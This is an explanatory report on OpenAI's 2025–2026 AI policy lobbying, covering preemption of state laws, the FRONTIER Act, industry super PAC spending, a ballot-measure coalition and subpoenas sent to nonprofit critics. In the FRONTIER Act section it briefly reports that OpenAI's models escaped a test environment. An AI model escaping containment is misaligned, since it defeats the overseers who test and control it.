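For the replacement, OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, to have CAISI build up a supply of independent assessors, and to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. In July Lehane also proposed requiring companies to undergo independent audits, report incidents, meet strong security standards and protect whistleblowers. He argued that federal testing would prevent harm, while other approaches mostly assign blame afterwards.

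On September 9 Lehane went further and asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. Developers' duties would increase with the capabilities of their models. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI would accept these rules for itself, which is far more than the voluntary access it offered in 2025.

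OpenAI's argument about competition has almost reversed. In March 2025 it presented state regulation as a handicap in the race with China. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that strong safeguards are "not a concession against innovation", because people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust. These claims are compatible if OpenAI objected only to state rules. But its 2025 submission didn't ask for mandatory federal rules instead, although it was an obvious opportunity to argue that trust depends on binding safeguards.

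OpenAI's June formula uses the word "comprehensive", which it has not defined. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, call a thin federal law comprehensive and support preemption on that basis. Lehane has said that OpenAI expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not specify whether he meant above existing state laws or only above current federal requirements, which are mostly voluntary.

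The word "risks" is also broad. A federal law might require developers to publish their test results, while a state law might ban the release of models that fail those tests. Both laws would address the same risk, so OpenAI's formula would apparently let the federal law displace the stricter state law.

### Reverse federalism

Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." If California, New York, Illinois and other large states adopt the same core rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, developers will follow those rules everywhere, and Congress can later turn them into federal law.

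The plan lets developers prepare one set of documents, and people in states without a law still benefit from what companies do to comply with other states' laws. It also gives Congress a tested model to copy. OpenAI supported the audit requirement in a Massachusetts bill, so the core requirements can spread to states that had no part in writing them.

But OpenAI wants the states to converge, which limits what they can try. In July Lehane said that states should remain laboratories of democracy "in areas beyond frontier safety", such as protecting children and regulating electricity. By September his position had softened. He said that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", though he still encouraged states to converge on common safeguards.

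The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if the question is "which state rules, not whether". OpenAI had backed frontier safety frameworks and youth protections, but had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal penalties and the power to suspend AI companies' operations in the state. The article also says large laboratories already do everything on Lehane's federal list, so a law based on it would require little change from them.

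Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, put the criticism more sharply. The constant in OpenAI's lobbying, in this view, is "who holds the pen": the company supports state laws, federal laws or changes to either as long as it can help write them. Stan also pointed to the super PAC money that OpenAI's president had put behind federal preemption. (Two weeks later he was reportedly withdrawing that support, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.)

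There is good evidence that OpenAI wants to write the rules itself. It lobbied New York to replace the state's bill with California's text, and Lehane has told states which elements are essential. But this criticism is nearly impossible to disprove, since almost every company wants to influence the rules it has to follow, and one that promised to cooperate actively with policy institutions could hardly avoid taking part in the drafting. Wanting to write the rules breaks the cooperation pledge only if OpenAI hides what it is asking for or rejects good rules because others wrote them. Its silence on Florida is weak evidence of such a rejection, because a company may have sound reasons to dislike a power to shut it down and has no duty to comment on every proposal.

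OpenAI does give up less by accepting rules that match its existing practice, but a duty enforced by a fine benefits the public more than a practice the company can abandon next year.

### The three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, the day after OpenAI published its agenda, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

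The draft combined a ceiling on state frontier safety laws with a partial moratorium on other state laws about AI development. The safety part was a ceiling because the federal duties resembled those in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" those three laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. The moratorium would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

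Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. He called preemption a "generational mistake" because states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify displacing state law. In his view, a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

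Steinhauser's test is sensible, and the draft partly met it. It would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. But a state that discovered a new danger from the way companies train their models would have had to wait up to three years or persuade Congress to act. The time limit offered some protection, because states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing further.

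In a July post, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward", said many of its provisions were "thoughtful and worthy of support", and added that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He did not name those provisions or comment on the freeze, so legislators could not tell from the post whether OpenAI wanted preemption to be broader, narrower or longer.

The White House was also discussing preemption with Congress in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering limits on state AI laws in exchange for support for child online safety legislation, though no text existed. On the day of that report, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI. Whether states can keep investigating the company this way depends heavily on how Congress words any preemption clause.

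### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

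The bill sorts developers by size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The top tier, which presumably includes OpenAI, consists of companies that have over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development during the previous three years. These companies would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, give it access to unredacted records, and be assessed at least every six months.

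The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it follows its own framework. SB 53 has nothing like this. But the standard for adequacy is fairly loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass even if considerable risk remained.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring prison sentences. No state law that OpenAI has endorsed gives officials comparable power over a model.

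In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. This is much narrower than the June draft's three-year ban on laws about development. But the preemption section, as reproduced in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no expiry date.

The sponsors evidently intend the clause to cover existing laws, though a court might read the word "new" as sparing them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the three that OpenAI endorsed in June. If the bill passed, it would probably affect state powers as follows.

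| State power | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Require published frameworks and risk assessments | Lost |
| Require independent audits for catastrophic risk | Lost |
| Require incident reports to the state | Lost, though attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports |
| Fine developers for breaking the rules | Kept in part, because attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal duties |
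| Protect whistleblowers | Probably kept, because the three areas do not mention it |
| Protect children who use chatbots | Kept |
| Apply general consumer protection and criminal law | Kept, if the law does not target AI developers |
| Ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have | Unclear |

The last row shows how OpenAI's June wording differs from the bill. Read literally, the bill would allow a state ban on dangerous releases, because such a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or a report. OpenAI's wording would rule it out, because the ban addresses the same frontier safety risks as the federal law. Even under the bill, developers would probably argue in court that the federal system displaces such a ban.

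The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's SB 53 on incident reporting in one important respect. It would require a report of stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. But it would also prevent California from fixing gaps in its own reporting law, for example by extending incident reporting to models still in training, a change similar to one OpenAI itself asked the state to make in August.

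Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends largely on how often the rules will need to change. The case for a ceiling is strongest for audits. Lehane wants consistent federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He has a point, because secrets would be more likely to leak if several states sent different auditors into the same laboratory. The case is weaker for incident reports, since a company can send the same report to two governments with little extra effort. Congress could therefore make its audit rules a ceiling and its reporting rules a floor. OpenAI has not publicly proposed such a split.

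### Has OpenAI backed a federal bill?

On September 15, at a roundtable with legislators in Washington, OpenAI's Lehane expressed support for the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Lehane had listed audits in July among the things a federal law should require, and in September he tied that request to a specific bill.

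OpenAI supports parts of the bill but had apparently not endorsed all of it by early December 2026. Without a list of the parts it supports, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is asking for a stronger bill or a weaker one. It may want changes because the sponsors' summary contains no mandatory testing by CAISI and no measures of recursive self-improvement, both of which the company had requested. It may also dislike the emergency orders or the size of the fines.

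OpenAI and its critics now agree on much about federal AI law, and their clearest remaining disagreement is over whether it should preempt state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026) on September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Encode called, as OpenAI had, for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition also insisted that the government, not AI companies, set the standards. Lehane had likewise called for "democratically accountable standards" to replace laboratories' private rules. But the coalition asked Congress for "a strong floor" that would leave states free to add rules, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

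Congress was unlikely to settle the question before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to act had essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on that bill after it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. This slowness supports the critics' case, because under a permanent ceiling only Congress could correct a mistake in the reporting or audit rules.

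According to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI planned a new campaign for the weeks between the elections and the swearing-in of the next Congress on January 3. The company would lobby Congress more aggressively and promote "speed limits", its name for mandatory safeguards that keep people in control of the most powerful systems. Some of the proposals were new and others repackaged. The plans Lehane described were aimed partly at 2028 presidential candidates and did not include a particular federal bill or new terms for preemption.

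Democrats then won both chambers. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law in the next few weeks, it will expire with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027. OpenAI could then say which version of the preemption clause it supports, and whether it would still want the federal duties if Congress let states set stricter ones.

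## Who pays for political campaigns on AI, and what is OpenAI's part?

AI companies, investors and executives spent heavily to influence who would sit in the Congress that meets in January 2027, which may decide how far federal law overrides state AI laws. OpenAI says it has given nothing to candidates. The company has spent money on lobbying and a campaign for a California ballot measure, while its president, Greg Brockman, has given tens of millions of dollars to political groups under his own name.

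### OpenAI's lobbyists

OpenAI reports its federal lobbying costs every quarter. In 2025 it spent just under $3 million, roughly 70% more than the year before, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One (summarised in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*). Its spending set a company record in each of the next two quarters, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

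| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | about $1.8 million |
| 2025 | just under $3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |

The government watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter, though the combined figure doesn't show how much of the rise was OpenAI's. OpenAI is still a fairly small lobbyist, and Meta spent nearly nine times as much in 2025.

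A federal lobbying report lists the subjects a company raised and the bodies it contacted, but the company doesn't have to disclose what it asked for. So the filings can't show whether OpenAI's private requests matched its public positions. They also leave out executives' donations and shadow lobbying.

Federal lobbying reports also leave out ballot campaigns, because those are aimed at voters. In California, OpenAI pledged $10 million to a campaign on children's use of chatbots, more than it spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026.

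OpenAI has also expanded its policy staff. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three hires for state policy in September. Jessica Schumer took charge of the Northeast. She had led Amazon's policy work in New York and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican from Meta, took the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan took state policy on cyber defence. The appointments suit OpenAI's "reverse federalism", which requires people who know the legislators in each large state. Curi credits the company with already influencing the transparency laws in California and New York.

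### Leading the Future

The largest political network in the AI industry is Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It set out to support friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

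Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the total raised by its main committee by the end of March 2026 at $75.5 million, almost all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, together a third of the total. Smaller donors included the AI search company Perplexity and Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, according to NOTUS.

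The main committee passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and the newsletter Citation Needed points out that it doesn't have to name its donors. The public would probably not know if anyone connected with OpenAI gave to it.

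Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. Sledge (2026) analysed campaign records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

In September 2025 the Brockmans gave the same amount, $25 million, to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to a news story reposted by techyes. Together the two gifts came to more than 16 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year. Trump signed his order against state AI laws three months after the MAGA Inc. donation, but the timing is poor evidence that the money influenced him, since his allies in Congress had been trying to block such laws since the spring.

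### Bores and the midterms

Leading the Future's biggest campaign was against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The group spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, but he came second.

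The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which makes the result hard to call a victory for lighter regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin, so the result does not show that the money defeated him.

The network was more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny reported that it had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26. Most of its eventual spending went to safe seats. In its main effort to win a competitive race, its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate election in South Carolina. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

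White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had received such money and had a result by the next morning. This count is a rough guide to Leading the Future's own performance, because it includes races funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on one Ohio race, and by AI groups that disagree with one another. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concluded that the groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into wins.

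The money may still have bought more than election results show. White argues that such groups give relatively small sums to near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty. A member of Congress who accepted help in a safe seat will vote on federal preemption even if the help made no difference to the election.

### What OpenAI and Brockman said in June

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI employees were criticising Brockman's donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). On June 1, Jason Kwon gave staff a preview of a public statement, according to internal messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

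OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It promised to be transparent if that changed. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future personally, that OpenAI neither directed the group's activities nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views. It also asked all groups working on AI policy to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, the practice of disguising an organised campaign as independent public support.

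Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction Leading the Future had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The group had said the couple would give a second $25 million in early 2026. Brockman did not announce the change publicly, and it became known only when The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on September 30.

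Some employees went further and said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger AI regulation. In a North Carolina congressional race, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which she lost.

### How separate are they?

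OpenAI's account is plausible as far as it goes. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending, which would be odd if his company had been choosing the targets. OpenAI and Leading the Future also worked against each other in New York in June, when OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act and Leading the Future helped keep one of the act's authors out of Congress.

Super PACs may not coordinate with candidates, but they may take money and advice from companies. OpenAI could therefore have helped to run Leading the Future without breaking that rule, so the group's legal independence from candidates is not evidence that it was independent of OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that even the coordination ban needs stronger enforcement.

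Good evidence of coordination would be a record of OpenAI repaying Brockman, its policy staff helping to choose which candidates to attack, or the two organisations timing their lobbying and advertising together. Shared aims are much weaker evidence. Both organisations wanted federal preemption and had lobbied New York's governor over the RAISE Act, but they might well have done that without speaking to each other, since they had the same interests.

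It is harder to separate Brockman from OpenAI. He signed the White House accord on the company's behalf in September, and in November he and Altman published its proposal for shared safety standards. A legislator negotiating with OpenAI may find that its president has paid for advertisements against her. She can't easily tell which of his two roles matters more, and a statement that he acted in a personal capacity doesn't help her much.

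None of this matters on the narrow reading of the cooperation pledge, but it matters more on the procedural reading, which requires good faith. Brockman's donations cannot break the pledge directly, because OpenAI made it and he did not. But the company also promised in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. A president who pays to defeat the legislator who wrote a law that his company recommends to other states has roughly that kind of conflict.

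The possible effect on other legislators is the more serious concern. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. In White's view, Fairshake's power in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of it. Anyone thinking of sponsoring a frontier safety bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in opposition spending. Public First's spending reduces that danger, but legislators can't count on a rival company's money.

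OpenAI could easily have dealt with much of this by saying that it disagreed with the campaign against Bores. Its June statement, published during that campaign, didn't mention him. Brockman's decision to stop giving to the group was more useful, but it had already received his first $25 million. He told staff he was stopping because of the distraction, and he didn't renounce the group's aims.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

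The California ballot campaign involves OpenAI's own money. It began with a bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots, sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a ballot measure on the same issue, and OpenAI responded with a competing one.

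In January 2026 the two organisations dropped their rival proposals and supported a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported. Under the measure, companies would have to:

- use technology to estimate or check users' ages
- prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with children
- give parents control over their children's use of AI
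- stop advertising aimed at children

Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined text itself. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company had accepted wording from an organisation it had recently been fighting.

Other child safety groups opposed the measure. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules on it. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, so the company had a direct financial interest in any limit on lawsuits.

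The campaign organisation behind the measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, caused a separate dispute. Three OpenAI lawyers set it up as a political action committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation that Mysterium VPN summarises. It launched publicly on March 17. OpenAI was still its only funder in April, according to Wikipedia's article on the coalition.

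Organisers the coalition recruited told the Standard they'd had no indication of OpenAI's role, Futurism reported. At least two organisations withdrew their support after finding out. One organiser called the emails they had received "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had discovered the connection himself and declined to join. He wanted OpenAI to leave the rules to parents, advocates and public health professionals.

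OpenAI can fairly say that it never hid its support for the measure, which it had announced in a joint press release. NBC Bay Area's report, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, also presented the company as joining forces with the coalition. But "joining" is misleading, because OpenAI had founded the group and paid for all of it. A children's charity would reasonably treat an invitation from the maker of ChatGPT differently from one sent by fellow advocates, and the people who wrote the emails presumably understood that.

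Openness would not have been difficult. When OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which brings together companies, officials and nonprofits, the institute announced it in *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*. Groups dealing with the institute can therefore take the membership into account.

The coalition also makes the June statement look incomplete. OpenAI wrote that many technology companies had started employee-funded PACs or paid for existing ones to shape public opinion on AI, and that it had not. This is literally defensible, because the coalition was a new committee, OpenAI funded it with company money, and it promoted a ballot measure instead of candidates. But most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had no political action committee. In the same statement, OpenAI condemned astroturfing and asked to be judged by its public actions,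 but it didn't mention the coalition or explain what its partners had been told.

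## Why did OpenAI subpoena nonprofit critics?

Between August and October 2025, OpenAI sent third-party subpoenas, which are legal demands for material from people outside a lawsuit, to at least seven nonprofits, and its lawyers demanded that its critics name their donors. OpenAI says it wanted to know whether Elon Musk was behind the groups. Some of its demands fit that purpose, but others went far beyond it, including one for everything that a sponsor of SB 53 had written about the bill. A few months after demanding the names of its critics' donors, OpenAI founded a children's safety coalition whose recruits did not know who was paying for it.

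### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. In his federal lawsuit, he also tried to stop the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025.

OpenAI (2025) countersued in April of that year, alleging that Musk, who now owned a competing AI company, was running a "relentless" campaign against it through press attacks, social media posts, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. Musk had made the $97.4 billion bid in February and had reportedly tried to involve Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta too. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta objected, saying it had not joined the bid and OpenAI should ask the companies that had.

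The counterclaims made Musk's own behaviour part of the case. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, proof of the payments might have helped the company show that he had harassed it.

In American civil cases, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge. The subpoena must seek material relevant to a claim or defence, and it must not put an undue burden on the recipient. A recipient who thinks it goes too far can object in writing, and the side that sent it must then go to court if it still wants the documents. *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026), a ruling in an unrelated case, explains that judges have discretion to enforce a subpoena or quash (cancel) it. Campaign groups can also argue that the First Amendment protects their internal messages and donor lists, because people may stop supporting a group if its opponents can find out who they are.

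### Who received the subpoenas

In October 2025, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. Field (2025) identified the seven below in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge. All of them had criticised the restructuring or campaigned on AI safety.

| Recipient | Date, where known | Its work on OpenAI or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin | Early August 2025 | Supported some of Musk's arguments in court; sponsored SB 53 |
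| The Midas Project, and its founder Tyler Johnston | August 19 | Published a critical report on OpenAI and organised an open letter |
| Future of Life Institute, and its president Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on October 2 | Campaigns on large-scale risks from AI |
| San Francisco Foundation | | Asked the state to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets |
| Ekō | | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
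| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | | Took part in the Not For Private Gain campaign |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | | Opposed OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model |

### Nathan Calvin and Encode

Encode had three full-time employees. It had filed an amicus brief in Musk's case. An amicus brief offers the judge legal arguments from someone who is not a party to the case.

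Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin. A sheriff's deputy knocked on Calvin's door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. At the time, SB 53 was before the California Assembly, and OpenAI was asking Governor Newsom for an exemption from most of it.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September but described only questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. On October 10, Calvin revealed that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, he told Goldman (2025) that he had waited until Newsom signed the bill because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it.

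OpenAI's Jason Kwon then published the full list of requests, which thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post hostile to the company. One request was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said OpenAI wanted his texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request does not mention those people, but he described its effect correctly, since it covered any message about the bill to or from anyone.

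That would have been especially awkward for OpenAI's own staff. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees. If anyone had privately told Encode why OpenAI's workers needed that protection, OpenAI's lawyers could have obtained their messages.

### Tyler Johnston and The Midas Project

Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee. On August 19 his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston was travelling in California, so he received the papers by email. There were two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for his organisation.

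OpenAI asked The Midas Project to identify all its funders and say when and how much each had given. It also asked for every document about OpenAI's governance and structure, any possible changes to them, and potential investments in the company. Johnston said that complying would in effect have told OpenAI about everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and former OpenAI employees. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, he described the demand as if it had named former employees and congressional offices, but like Calvin, he was describing what a broad request would cover.

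Johnston had good reason to worry about his sources. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. The group also held private information about the more than 10,000 people who had signed its open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon replied to Calvin the same day Calvin posted. He wrote that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode was among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk. Kwon found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and he said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

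He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" that involved no accusation of wrongdoing and no penalty. In his view, a group that involves itself in a lawsuit should expect a subpoena, and if Encode had no relevant documents, it could say so. He denied that the subpoena had anything to do with opposition to SB 53.

Kwon also defended the visit to Calvin's home, writing that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor and that deputies commonly work part-time as process servers. He had been told that someone called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. If so, the visit was less of an ambush than Calvin's account suggests.

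In a second statement, Kwon said several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He added that subpoenas routinely ask for "all" documents, that lawyers on both sides then negotiate a narrower request, and that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53.

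Ann O'Leary, who later represented OpenAI in the talks over California's child safety bill, had made the same case to the San Francisco Standard. She wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors and complained that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

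### How well the demands fit the lawsuit

OpenAI made nine requests to Encode, and they differ a great deal in how closely they relate to Musk.

| What OpenAI asked for | Connection with the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Material on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Close |
| Material on coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's work on OpenAI or the case | Close for Musk, looser for the others |
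| Encode's communications with any of them about OpenAI or the case | Close for Musk, looser for the others |
| Material on donations, loans or investments from Musk | Close |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Partial, since it would expose donors unconnected with Musk |
| Everything on OpenAI's governance and structure, and possible changes to them | Weak, since OpenAI has its own records |
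| Everything on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Weak, except for any involvement by Musk |
| Material on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Close |
| Everything on Musk's bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Close in subject, but Encode was an unlikely source |

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, criticized even the questions about Musk. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant, given how speculative the links were. The opening summary of the harassment campaign in OpenAI's counterclaims does not mention nonprofits either, but a covert campaign would naturally be missing from a list of known attacks. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter, accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask outsiders about Musk,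 provided the requests were well founded and narrow. Page's view seems the better one, and he has no wish to help the company.

The request about SB 53 is much harder to justify. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's corporate structure, and the bill was about safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. The documents could have mattered if Musk had secretly paid for the bill to hurt OpenAI. But the law also covers xAI, so he would have been paying to regulate his own company. OpenAI could have tested even this theory by asking only for messages that involved Musk or his associates.

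Kwon's point about the word "all" doesn't justify the SB 53 request. OpenAI also asked for all documents about Musk's donations to Encode, but that request is narrow because its subject is narrow. The subject of the other request is SB 53, and it mentions Musk only after the word "including", as one example of what OpenAI wanted. Kwon also weakened his denial by writing that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53".

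Like Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology received a subpoena about legislation. According to Field, OpenAI reportedly asked the group for all its documents on SB 1047, a vetoed safety bill, and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring. AB 501 concerned the same subject as Musk's lawsuit, but it is hard to see how SB 1047 was relevant to the case.

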